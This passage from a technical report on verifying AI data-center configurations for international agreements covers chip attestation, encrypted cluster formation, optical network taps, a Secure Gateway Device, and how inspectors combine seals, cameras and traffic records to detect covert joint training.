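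Ordinary telemetry is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is still a useful cross-check because a covert adversary would have to keep any false reports consistent with the inspectors' findings and the camera footage, possibly for years.

### Signed device identities

The Verifier can put more trust in a report if the device signs it with a key that the Prover can't copy. This is attestation. It replaces a name that an administrator chose with an identity that the manufacturer built into the hardware, and it works roughly as follows:

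1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and publishes the matching public key.
2. When the device starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware and settings.
3. The Verifier sends the device a random number, so that an old answer won't work.
4. The device signs the number and the fingerprint with its private key.
5. The Verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with an approved version.

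*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts attestation with secure boot, which stops a device from running firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, whereas attestation needs a private key that stays secret, because anyone who obtained it could forge the device's reports. Physically protecting the chip is therefore more important for attestation.

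Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, points out that processors, GPUs and network chips can already prove in this way that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. The SL5 draft standard for AI labs, by Thiergart and colleagues, would go further by requiring accelerators to authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the server's ordinary processor.

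Attestation supports only half of the membership claim. If all 128 GPUs in the 16-server cluster return valid signatures, the Verifier knows that the declared chips exist and are working, but learns nothing about undeclared chips.

To establish that nobody has diverted exported chips, the Verifier also has to know where the chips are, which it can't learn from a signature alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted device at a known location. Data needs about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through optical fiber and back, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometers away. This would typically identify only the country, but a trusted device very close to the chips could locate them much more precisely.

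It is harder to prove that a set of genuine chips forms one particular machine. In a June 2026 conference talk, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), listed this among the industry's open problems. The system has to bind its parts together so that nobody can swap one part for another or relay an answer from a device elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues likewise leave open how to combine checks on individual devices into a system that verifies how many chips are connected.

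### Giving keys only to listed chips

Encryption can help with the other half of the membership claim. An undeclared chip may still have a cable to the cluster, but it can't take part in a computation if it can't read the data. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure called encrypted cluster formation, which the guarantee processor beside each AI chip would carry out in their flexHEG design:

1. The Prover declares a graph showing which chips may send data to which others, with an identity for each chip.
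2. Each guarantee processor extracts from the graph the list of chips to which its own chip will send data.
3. It asks an outside authority to approve the list. The authority returns a certificate and the listed chips' public keys, and can add limits on bandwidth or time.
4. The processor generates a random session key for encrypting everything its chip sends.
5. It encrypts a copy of this session key for each approved recipient and sends the copies out.
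6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that they have permission to communicate with the sender.
7. They use the key to decrypt the incoming data.

In the four-server example, the chips in servers A and B would share one set of keys, and those in C and D another. The undeclared cable between the switches could still carry data, but neither group could read what the other sent, so the cable would be useless for joint training. Telemetry would still report the cable, but the cap on cluster size would no longer depend on how quickly someone noticed it.

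In another version of step 3, each processor looks up the public keys in a table stored at the site. This removes the need for the outside authority, but the Verifier receives no report. If the outside authority has to approve every graph, the Verifier learns the cluster's configuration before each job starts. Rival states could each publish a table of the chips whose manufacture they had monitored, and anyone could compare the tables.

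Approval also lets the owner replace broken chips in an orderly way. After a repair, the owner submits a new graph with the new chip's identity in place of the old one. The owner of a 576-GPU pod, with about one GPU fault a week, would need to do this often, so a slow authority would be a serious nuisance. As a safeguard for owners, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could keep working after its operating license expired if it could confirm that it was in a small enough cluster with little outside bandwidth.

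Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI computations often send the same data to many chips. A single compromised chip therefore holds the key of every chip that sends to it, and whoever controls it could read those senders' transmissions or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could occasionally sign a summary of their earlier messages with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't keep the data secret. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised devices might be enough to join supposedly separate clusters, whereas other kinds of restriction fail only if someone compromises every chip.

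Some network switches perform calculations on the data passing through them, such as adding up gradients. These switches have to decrypt the data first, so they need their own guarantee processors and keys. Switches that only forward data can leave it encrypted.

The procedure also takes time in a large cluster. If each of 9,216 chips sends data directly to every other one, the processors have to encrypt and deliver about 85 million copies of session keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a central service could reduce this work.

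Encrypting the data itself costs less than one might expect. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte. An NVIDIA H100 can move 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so the share of its computing power needed is

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 percent

This figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and dedicated circuits would probably do the work more efficiently. Randomly checking a small part of the traffic would take even fewer resources, but O'Gara and colleagues expect it to be less secure.

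### What 2026 products encrypt

Link encryption has moved quickly from proposal to product. The H100 could encrypt traffic between a GPU and its server, but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could report only that NVIDIA had suggested NVLink encryption might be possible in the next generation, Blackwell. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin rack. NVIDIA says the protection covers the whole rack, and according to VentureBeat it encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink switches. By June the rack was in production, and Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* listed 11 cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

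Attestation is also moving from single chips to racks. Nertney and Gilson describe the task as attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. Many clusters are far larger than a rack, so a Verifier would need evidence about the links between racks as well as those inside them. One site that NVIDIA is planning with a partner would have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, or about 382 racks of 72. NVIDIA offers network encryption at up to 800 Gb/s, so encrypting the links between racks should be feasible.

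These products let a cloud customer keep data secret from the company that runs the machines. Unlike the Verifier, the customer has no reason to restrict how many chips join a computation, and usually wants more. To enforce a cap on cluster size, the Verifier or another outside party would have to approve which chips receive keys.

Thiergart and colleagues point out a more basic weakness, which is that manufacturers' threat models (their lists of the attacks a product should withstand) exclude physical attacks. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer, since a reputable cloud company is unlikely to take its own servers apart to steal data. But a Verifier needs protection from physical attacks, because the suspect owns the building and can spend months alone with the hardware. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues also found that some of Blackwell's protections depended on a secure area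 in the server's CPU, so a Verifier would have to trust that chip as well as the GPU. They advise AI companies to press chipmakers for better protection early, because security features take years to develop.

Incomplete standards are another obstacle. In 2025 Aarne described the existing tools as a patchwork and argued that governments can't mandate verification, or make agreements about it, without precise standards. A year later Nertney and Gilson still reported inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. So although new racks have encryption, the rules that would let an outsider rely on it are still incomplete.

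### Matching device reports to the physical record

Physical checks can compensate for some of these weaknesses. Seals and enclosures protect the private keys, and guards limit who gets near them. On their first visit, inspectors could also record which public key belongs to the chip in each tray and then seal the tray. A later signature from that key, with the seal unbroken, is good evidence that the same chip is still there. Without the seal, the Verifier has to rely on the chip's own defenses, which were not designed to resist tampering by its owner.

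Telemetry covers changes that cameras miss, such as someone activating a disabled port or changing a switch setting. The chips in a replacement tray can also report their identities when the tray starts up. Aarne proposes combining these reports with tamper-evident cameras and access logs that outside parties could check.

Most of the reports would be routine. If each of the roughly 41 hardware stops a day at a site with 100,000 chips meant restarting an eight-GPU server with 24 network connections, the Verifier would receive nearly 1,000 reports of lost links every day. Software could discard a report once the link came back between the same two devices. It should keep reports of any link that returned with a different device at the far end, and of any link in a port that had been empty.

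The remaining changes should match the footage and the work orders, and a replacement chip's signature should appear soon after the repair. If a link changes while the aisle is empty, the cause is probably a fault or a new software setting, and the Verifier can ask for the switch's records. If a technician opens a rack and no device reports any change, the visit may have been harmless, or it may have involved equipment that doesn't report to the management software, so that rack is a good one to open at the next inspection.

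## Records of chip communication and network taps

A traffic record shows which devices in a cluster exchanged data, how much, and when. A map of the cluster's links shows only which chips could exchange data. In the four-server example, a traffic record would show whether any data had passed through the undeclared link between the two switches.

A full record has an entry for each transfer, with the sender, the receiver, the time, the number of bytes and a fingerprint of the data. Recording continues between inspections, so it supports the constancy claim as well as the claims about wiring and isolation. But a cable that has never carried data leaves no entry, so inspectors still have to look for cables.

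### Logs kept by chips and taps placed on links

Baker and colleagues think logs kept by the AI chip itself could reveal the most about its use, because they can cover its computations as well as its messages. But both sides would have to trust the chip and its suppliers, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

In the flexHEG proposal, a guarantee processor beside each chip would log the chip's communication, including transfers that never leave the rack. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

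A network tap is a separate device that the Verifier places on a link to copy the traffic. It doesn't need support from the chip and can often work with existing equipment.

| | Log built into the chip | Companion processor (flexHEG) | Network tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The chip's computations and messages | Data entering and leaving the chip | Data on one link |
| Existing clusters | Only if the chips have suitable features | Partly | Yes, on suitable fiber |
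| What both sides must trust | The chip | The processor and its enclosure | A few simple optical parts |
| Main gap | A compromised chip can keep a false log | A compromised processor can do the same | Traffic that doesn't cross a tapped link |

Taps look like the better choice for an agreement between rival states in the next few years, because each side can use chips it made itself. Monitoring every chip with a guarantee processor would be more valuable in the long run, if the processor's enclosure proves secure.

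### From a beam of light to a random challenge

A tap on an optical fiber works in five steps:

1. **Copy the light.** A splitter, made by fusing glass fibers together, diverts perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the light to the tap. The rest continues to its destination without passing through any electronics.
2. **Hash the traffic.** The tap turns the light back into bits and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each group of packets. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, is fast enough for this.
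3. **Send the hash.** Only the hash goes to the Verifier. With a common method it is 32 bytes long, however much data it covers.
4. **Keep the data.** The Prover stores the original traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce that traffic exactly. It can also keep a manifest, which lists the job each group of hashes belongs to.
5. **Challenge a sample.** Weeks or months later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover has to produce the matching data.

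The Prover delivers this data to a small group of isolated computers inside its own facility. They recompute the hashes, repeat the declared computation and release only a result that both sides agreed on in advance. In Cankaya's system, a Prover that can't produce data matching the hash fails the challenge outright. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

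The tap has to distinguish a packet's contents from its headers, which hold the addresses and other delivery information. Headers often contain random numbers that nobody normally keeps. If the hash covered the headers, an honest Prover who had stored only the contents couldn't reproduce it.

The chance of detection is calculated the same way for random challenges as for random inspections. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing a Prover who misreports 0.1 percent of its records.

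They also estimate how much data the Prover would have to store. A site with 100,000 GPUs that only answered users could send out 200 million tokens per second. If each token traveled in its own 200-byte message, a year's traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, or about 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million. This is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site, and compression or better packaging could greatly reduce the storage needed.

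### How each side checks the other's device

The Prover has good reason to object to a tap, since the tap is the Verifier's device and reads confidential data inside the Prover's building. The design therefore puts a second splitter on the fiber that carries the hashes out, which gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The Prover also has the original traffic, so it can recompute each hash and check that the tap has added nothing.

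A dishonest tap might still hide information in the timing of its messages or in the light itself. The Prover therefore receives the hashes on its own device, which generates new light to retransmit them at fixed times. A third splitter returns a copy of the outgoing hashes to the tap for comparison, so the Verifier can check that the Prover's device hasn't altered them.

Neither side has to trust the other's chip, but both have to trust the splitters, which are pieces of glass that inspectors can examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory. In Cankaya's version, the tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

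Hashes can still reveal the data they cover if they cover too little of it. A language model may have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable packet, the Verifier could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and look up the token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one fast chip could recover a plausible sequence of about seven tokens within a month. They recommend including at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together, and 100 packets per hash is enough to eliminate the problem.

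### What taps would cost

The cost depends mainly on where the taps go. The table gives nacicankaya's April 2026 estimates, which compare the price of the tap hardware with the cost of the whole site.

| Tapped links | What crosses them | Cost as a share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Users' requests, answers and administration | Under 0.01% |
| Storage | Models, training data and saved progress | 0.3–0.5% |
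| Optical compute links | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

The edge estimate starts with a unit of 32 servers, each with eight GPUs. Six servers read the users' requests and 26 write the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens per second for each server doing this second job, so the unit produces about 385,000. With 250 bytes per token, the traffic is

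385,000 × 250 × 8 ≈ 0.77 billion bits per second

or 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Nearly all of the 250 bytes are packaging. In OpenAI's format for sending answers token by token, the word "Hello" takes up 228 characters.

A site with 200,000 GPUs would therefore send out about 600 Gb/s. To be safe, nacicankaya multiplies this by 100 and estimates that the hardware needed, about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers, would cost $885,000. Epoch AI put the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, at about $9.3 billion, so the taps would cost just under 0.01 percent of that.

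The weakest assumption is how much other traffic crosses the edge, because no data on the real composition of edge traffic was available. NVIDIA's 576-GPU cluster for business customers has 14,400 Gb/s of links to the owner's network. If the owner used more than about 1 percent of that capacity, the traffic would exceed even the hundredfold margin. But tapping the full capacity at the same price per gigabit would add about 0.8 percent to the cluster's cost, so edge taps look affordable even if the traffic estimate is far too low.

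Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's file system averaged about 3 gigabytes per second, with peaks of about 40. Several units could share hashing equipment if they didn't all peak at once. Each unit would then need FPGAs and optical receivers worth about $35,000 to $60,000, compared with $12 million for the unit itself. This assumes the storage network already has single-mode fiber on at least one stretch. If not, new transceivers would add about $40,000.

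The compute links between units could carry up to 204,800 Gb/s in the same example, far too much to record in full, so the taps would hash only a random sample. Every link would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one fiber at a time to an FPGA. Sampling 0.01 percent of the traffic would mean hashing about 20 Gb/s. The equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of the unit's cost. The upper figure of 1.5 percent applies to links deeper inside the unit, where the owner might have to replace many transceivers.

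All these figures cover parts only. They leave out the guards, the shielding and the isolated computers that examine the samples.

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange has installed 60 FPGA-based devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic, under rules meant to expose traders who hide their activity. Supply would be a harder problem for taps on compute links. If the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs, tapping them would require about 58,600 optical switches, at one per 256 GPUs. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and LightCounting forecast more than 50,000 a year by 2029. nacicankaya therefore suggests starting with edge taps, adding storage taps within about a year and phasing in compute taps over several years.

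### Traffic that taps miss or can't read

A tap records only the traffic that crosses it, so it misses any communication between chips that stays below the tapped links. The largest gap is the copper links inside racks, because an optical splitter can't copy an electrical signal.

To record traffic on copper links, the switch manufacturer could build a monitoring output into its chips, or a device in the cable could read the signal and send it on. Current devices add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each time a signal passes through one. Both options need a manufacturer's help, and nacicankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production. The gap in monitoring will grow as racks get larger. NVIDIA plans racks with 576 GPUs, and nacicankaya thinks one of these could train a leading model by the standards of early 2026.

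Google's TPU pods have a similar gap at a much larger scale. A pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, enough for an entire leading training run, and none of the run's internal traffic would cross a tap placed between pods. Taps inside the pod would be difficult to add because Google sends light in both directions through the same fiber, and the equipment for this, along with the optical circuit switches, uses up much of the light that a splitter would need. The Verifier would have to rely on edge and storage taps, which could record the training data going in and the saved model coming out.

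Even ordinary fiber may not carry enough light to support a tap. A 90/10 splitter weakens the main signal by about half a decibel, and the short multimode links inside many clusters usually can't tolerate that loss. Measurements from Meta's data centers show that some links already receive much less light than others, so adding splitters everywhere would probably cause more failures. A 95/5 splitter takes less light from the link but leaves the tap with a weaker signal.

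Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but usually not its size or timing. If the Prover holds the keys, it can store them and give them to the isolated computers after the session. This doesn't work if the keys never leave secure hardware, as in the confidential computing that NVIDIA now offers for whole racks. In April 2026 most leading AI hardware, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators, still used unencrypted internal links.

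A Verifier that limits a cluster by controlling its encryption keys may therefore make its own taps much less useful. It could ask the owner to leave tapped links unencrypted, but would then lose the protection of encryption there. FlexHEG avoids this problem because the guarantee processor handles the data before encrypting it.

### Do the traffic and the declared job agree?

Inspectors can use traffic records to test a configuration. The amount of data one device sends to another should equal the amount the other receives, apart from losses and retransmissions. The pattern of traffic should also fit the declared job.

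In the example cluster, 16 eight-GPU servers are split into two separate groups of eight. The owner declares that each group is training its own ten-billion-parameter model, with a full copy on each server. Each group makes 10,000 updates a day. At two bytes per parameter, each gradient is 20 gigabytes.

The servers in a group have to average their gradients after each update. With the standard method for *n* servers, each server sends and receives

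2 × (*n* − 1) / *n* × gradient size = 2 × 7/8 × 20 = 35 gigabytes

At 10,000 updates a day, this comes to 350 terabytes (TB) per server, or 2,800 TB for the group. The table compares the declared job with two violations in which the groups secretly train one model together. In the first, they exchange 20 gigabytes each way after every update, and in the second, only after every 500 updates.

| Traffic per day | Declared job | Joint training, exchange after every update | Joint training, exchange every 500 updates |
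|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by one group | 2,800 TB | 3,000 TB | 2,800.4 TB |
| Received by the same group | 2,800 TB | 3,000 TB | 2,800.4 TB |
| Sent from one group to the other | 0 | 200 TB | 0.4 TB |

If repeated messages and routine maintenance make an honest group's total vary by 1 percent, or 28 TB, the total would expose the first violation but not the second. Comparing what a group sends with what it receives would expose neither, because joint training moves equal amounts of data in both directions.

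The Verifier therefore has to match transfers by sender and receiver. Every transfer should have a declared device at each end, and the records from both ends should show the same size and fingerprint. In the second violation, devices in one group send 0.4 TB a day to devices in the other. This is a tiny share of all the traffic, but the declared amount is zero, so the owner has to explain it.

Some switches make the matching harder. A switch that adds up gradients may take in eight transfers and send out one, so the Verifier needs to know which calculation it performed. Software that copies one message to many receivers turns one transfer into several.

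Sampling also makes detection slower. Suppose the second violation involves 20 exchanges a day over a tapped 400 Gb/s link, each lasting 0.4 seconds. Suppose also that the tap records the link for 0.01 percent of the time, in 864 random samples a day of ten milliseconds each. The chance that at least one sample coincides with an exchange is about 8 percent per day and 91 percent over 30 days. That should deter a covert adversary, although the violation could continue for weeks before the Verifier noticed.

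A captured sample can also show what the data was for. nacicankaya proposes that the owner's software label each transfer with its job, training step and type of data. The isolated computers could then repeat that part of the job and check whether the results match the sample. This matters when the owner has declared a link but may be using it for a different job.

For a cluster that answers users, a simpler check is to compare the output in the edge record with what the cluster can produce. If a 256-GPU unit can produce 385,000 tokens per second but sends out only 200,000, almost half its capacity is unaccounted for. This gap is only a reason to ask questions, because the GPUs may have been idle.

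Cankaya would go further and require that the isolated computers be able to use the activity recorded by the taps to recompute almost everything that leaves the cluster. It is uncertain how far this can work, because real traffic includes administration, temperature readings and error reports as well as answers. Proving from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared job is a related task, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Matching senders and receivers is much easier and is often enough to check a configuration.

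### The Secure Gateway Device

The most detailed design for an edge tap is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues first published on April 28, 2026, with another version in June. The gateway intercepts every packet, removes places where the Prover could hide a message, and sends the packet on, whereas an ordinary tap only copies traffic.

The gateway sits just inside the point where the owner decrypts traffic from outside. It replaces several values in packet headers that the sender can choose freely. Some of the new values have to be random for the network's security, but whoever chose them could use them to send a message. The two parties therefore generate them jointly. Each party's device commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. Neither party can control the result if the other's number is truly random.

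The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries much less information. It hashes traffic as an ordinary tap does, with splitters that let each side check the other's equipment. A delay of around ten milliseconds would matter little to someone reading an answer but would be far too long for links between chips that are training together.

The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. Repeating the same computation can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the Verifier has to allow some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current checking methods leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, about 40 times what a rule on complete training reports could allow.

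Exact repetition would close most of this gap. DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that produces identical results each time, reportedly with little loss of speed. The gateway also doesn't restrict information hidden in users' requests.

Cankaya and colleagues tested the idea only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center runs at 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times faster. They expect existing hardware to reach that speed, since researchers at Rice University have already built a device on a programmable switch that cleans headers and timing at such rates. Cankaya's group estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

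No hardware prototype or pilot of the gateway appears to be public. In a later working paper, Cankaya reports that the engineering firm Amodo is testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds of modern AI networks, and that nobody has yet built the packet-cleaning function directly into an FPGA's circuits. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley discussed small demonstrations made from ordinary parts, but that the work was still at a very early stage.

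Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on a proposed US-China agreement, estimates that technology for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to prepare. That seems more realistic than Cankaya's hope that states could install a full system in weeks or months, at least until someone has run a gateway at full speed and let a hostile team try to defeat it.

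## Combining the checks at one site

Suppose a company owns four scalable units of 576 GPUs, each in its own room with 72 eight-GPU servers. A single link of 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) leaves each room. The company may run all four units but not join them to train one model. At each GPU's rated speed of 10^16 operations per second, one unit would take 201 days to perform 10^26 operations, while all four together would take 50. The Verifier treats each unit as a separate cluster, so an undeclared cable between two rooms would make the isolation claim false.

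### From the first inspection to a broken seal

Inspectors start by counting the 288 servers, matching the GPUs to a register, and opening 29 servers chosen at random. If none of the 29 has been altered, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of all the servers have been. They then check each room's walls, floor and ceiling for openings, and confirm that both ends of all 1,152 of its compute cables stay inside.

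Before the inspectors leave, they seal the covers of the 288 servers and put a sealed cage around each of the 48 compute switches, for a total of 336 seals. They photograph the ports, save a map of the network and record each GPU's public key. Cameras cover the doors and aisles.

The Verifier also puts a tap on each outside link, because joint training with the compression used for Covenant-72B would fit easily within 1 Gb/s. The taps would record the training updates if the units exchanged them through their declared links.

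At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, the site has about one hardware fault a day, or 87 before the next quarterly inspection. Some faults need only a restart, and for the rest a technician swaps the faulty server for a spare that inspectors have already examined and sealed. The camera records the visit, the switches report lost links and then new ones, and the new server signs with keys from the list of spares. If any of these records disagree, the server goes on the list for the next inspection.

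Three months later, the inspectors return and find a broken seal on a switch cage in the third room. The company has no work order for the cage. A forbidden run could have finished since the last visit, so the Verifier issues a challenge and asks the company to account for it.

### What each check contributes

The table shows how far each check at the site tests the four claims. "Establishes" means that a check confirms a claim only for the day of the inspection, and only with the confidence that the sample allows.

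| Check | Membership | Wiring | Isolation | Constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, identifying and opening servers | Establishes | Leaves open | Supports | Supports |
| Tracing cables and ports | Leaves open | Establishes | Supports | Leaves open |
| Cameras and guards | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Supports |
| Seals | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Supports |
| Shielding and radio sensors | Leaves open | Leaves open | Supports | Leaves open |
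| Signed device reports | Supports | Supports | Leaves open | Supports |
| Taps on the outside links | Leaves open | Leaves open | Supports | Supports |

The bandwidth limit is not in the table because it restrains the units without testing any claim.

The rule against joining units depends on both isolation and constancy, and no single check establishes either. The checks on constancy cover the same three months in different ways, so one may catch what another misses. The checks on isolation mostly cover different routes by which data could leave the room. For example, shielding doesn't prevent data from leaving through an undeclared cable, and a check for such cables doesn't address data sent over the declared link.

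Baker and colleagues point out that a rational Prover will cheat in the part of the system where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. If the Verifier has a 90 percent chance of finding an extra cable but only a 20 percent chance of noticing joint training over the declared links, deterrence depends on the 20 percent chance, and improving the cable check would waste money. Baker and colleagues add that the rule is only approximate, since a Prover could also combine several small violations.

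### Independent checks and shared weaknesses

Several checks on the same violation can achieve much more than any one of them. Suppose someone joins two units with a cable. The next cable inspection has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, the cameras 40 percent, the seals 40 percent and the device reports 30 percent. (These numbers are only illustrative.) If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

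P(detect) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 87.4 percent

Now suppose that one guard force escorts the inspectors, maintains the cameras, stores the unused seals and protects the computers that collect device reports. If there is a 20 percent chance that the Prover has corrupted this force, and if all four checks then fail, the result is

P(detect) = (1 − 0.2) × 87.4 = 69.9 percent

| Checks in use | If independent | With the shared guard force |
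|---|---|---|
| Cable inspection | 50% | 40% |
| Cable inspection and cameras | 70% | 56% |
| Cable inspection, cameras and seals | 82% | 66% |
| All four | 87% | 70% |
| Any number of further checks | Approaches 100% | Never exceeds 80% |

The lower figure would still deter a company that had much more to lose than to gain. It might not deter a state that expected to gain four times as much from success as it would lose if caught, because deterring that state requires an 80 percent chance of catching it. Four independent checks would pass that threshold, but checks that all depended on the same guards would not, however many were added.

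Even 70 percent is too optimistic if the Prover knows that the weakness exists. The Prover can wait to cheat until it has corrupted the guards, and its chance of being caught is then zero. The secret rehearsals that Cankaya expects from a state would have a similar effect.

A shared weakness does less damage when it affects fewer checks. If only the cameras and seals came from one supplier, with the same 20 percent chance of a flaw that disabled both, the other two checks would still work and the total would be 83 percent. The Verifier should find out what its checks have in common before paying for a fifth. At this site, it could buy cameras from two manufacturers and keep the seals away from the people who guard the doors.

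Cankaya applies the same principle to the isolated computers that examine samples of the owner's data. There would be at least three sets, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, with different suppliers and as little common software as possible. Aircraft and spacecraft already compare the results of redundant computers, but mainly to catch random faults, whereas an attacker would look for a flaw that all the copies share.

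People can supply evidence that does not depend on the equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, partly because these could expose an attempt to defeat the technical checks. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, any of whom might talk. But joining two rooms with a cable would take far fewer people than developing a model. Baker and colleagues concede that the value of such programs depends on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty.

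### MIRI's reference design

Cankaya's working paper for MIRI combines many of these checks in one design for rival states. The design is meant to let a Verifier identify every computation an AI model performs, which is more ambitious than checking a configuration. It treats the parts of a site in three ways.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch; radio and sound from the servers; the cabling of the Verifier's taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
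| Inspected at random | Optical splitters and other simple parts that both sides rely on; whether the sensors work as specified; who made each device; any seals |
| Never trusted, even after inspection | Processing chips made or assembled outside the country that relies on them; software that the relying party neither made at home nor can prove correct |

The last row is strict because inspection cannot rule out hidden flaws in an advanced chip. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Under this rule, a Chinese Verifier could not rely on signatures from American GPUs. At the four-unit site, it could use signed device reports as a cross-check but could not base its conclusion on them.

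Cankaya calls physical security a prerequisite for the rest of the design. The paper follows a user's request through the system, assuming that the Prover can communicate with a unit only through the tapped link. If that assumption is false, the units could train together over an undeclared fifth link even while all four taps work perfectly. Guards, cameras and inspections have to make the assumption true by ensuring that the equipment is wired and installed correctly. They do not have to examine the inside of every chip.

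*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same premise. It describes two ways to verify computations, one using security features in the chips and the other using devices on the network. Both require mutual inspection of the hardware followed by continuous monitoring.

Baker and colleagues class cameras and building inspections as merely supplementary because they are asking whether a method could, by itself, verify how AI chips are used or rule out hidden ones. A camera can do neither, but they do expect cameras to help show that nobody has tampered with the chips or with other verification equipment. Physical checks provide much more of the answer to the narrower question of whether four rooms are still separate.

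The prerequisite is one of the least developed parts of the design. Cankaya leaves the secure setup of a site outside the paper's scope and lists the installation and power supply of the taps among the open questions. A mistake during setup could undermine all the evidence the taps later collect.

The design includes an optional memory challenge that could help after a suspected violation. The Verifier fills a unit's memory with random data and then asks for unpredictable pieces of it. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow answer suggests the data is elsewhere. If the memory is full of random data, it has no room for a partly trained model. Filling a unit's main memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that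 such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Accident or violation

The broken seal in the third room illustrates what Cankaya calls the attribution problem, in which a fault and cheating can leave the same evidence. Suppose one seal in 500 breaks by accident each quarter. An honest site with 336 seals then has a 49 percent chance of at least one broken seal each quarter. If the owner cheats in one quarter in a hundred, and always breaks a seal when it does, only about 2 percent of the quarters with a broken seal involve cheating.

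A second anomaly can greatly raise the chance that the owner is cheating. Suppose there is also an unexplained gap in the footage of that aisle, and that such gaps accompany 1 percent of accidental breaks but half of all violations. The chance of cheating then rises from 2 percent to about 51 percent. This calculation assumes that accidents to seals and cameras are unrelated. A power failure that damaged both an electronic seal and a camera would make an honest owner look guilty, so shared weaknesses can cause false accusations as well as missed violations.

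Cankaya points to the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The paper leaves the details of its escalation procedure open, but Baker and colleagues offer a series of increasingly costly steps, which could work like this at the site:

1. **Clarification.** The company explains the broken seal and produces the footage. Arms-control agreements have used standing commissions of experts for such exchanges.
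2. **Focused investigation.** Inspectors retrace the room's 1,152 compute cables, about 38 hours of work for one person, and compare the ports with the earlier photographs.
3. **More intrusive checks.** The company lets the Verifier see information that the agreement normally protects, such as more detailed results from the traffic records.
4. **A precautionary pause.** The company turns off some or all of the units during the investigation.
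5. **A partial penalty.** Other parties impose a limited sanction even though the evidence remains inconclusive.

In this example the first step is enough. The footage shows a technician opening the wrong cage during a repair to the one beside it, the device reports show no new link, and the ports match the photographs. The inspectors fit a new seal and record the mistake. If the footage had been missing, they would have retraced the cables, which would reveal an added cable that was still in place but might miss one that had been removed.

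Some evidence is lost for good, so it seems unlikely that any procedure could always distinguish error from malice. When the two cannot be told apart, the partial penalty discourages an owner from committing a series of violations that each look like an accident. The burden of a focused investigation also gives an honest owner a reason to keep good records.

The Verifier's equipment also needs a limit on faults. In Cankaya's design, the isolated computers release a result only if they agree. A dishonest Verifier could make its own computer disagree, and the missing result would reveal one bit of information about the owner's data. The two sides would therefore agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

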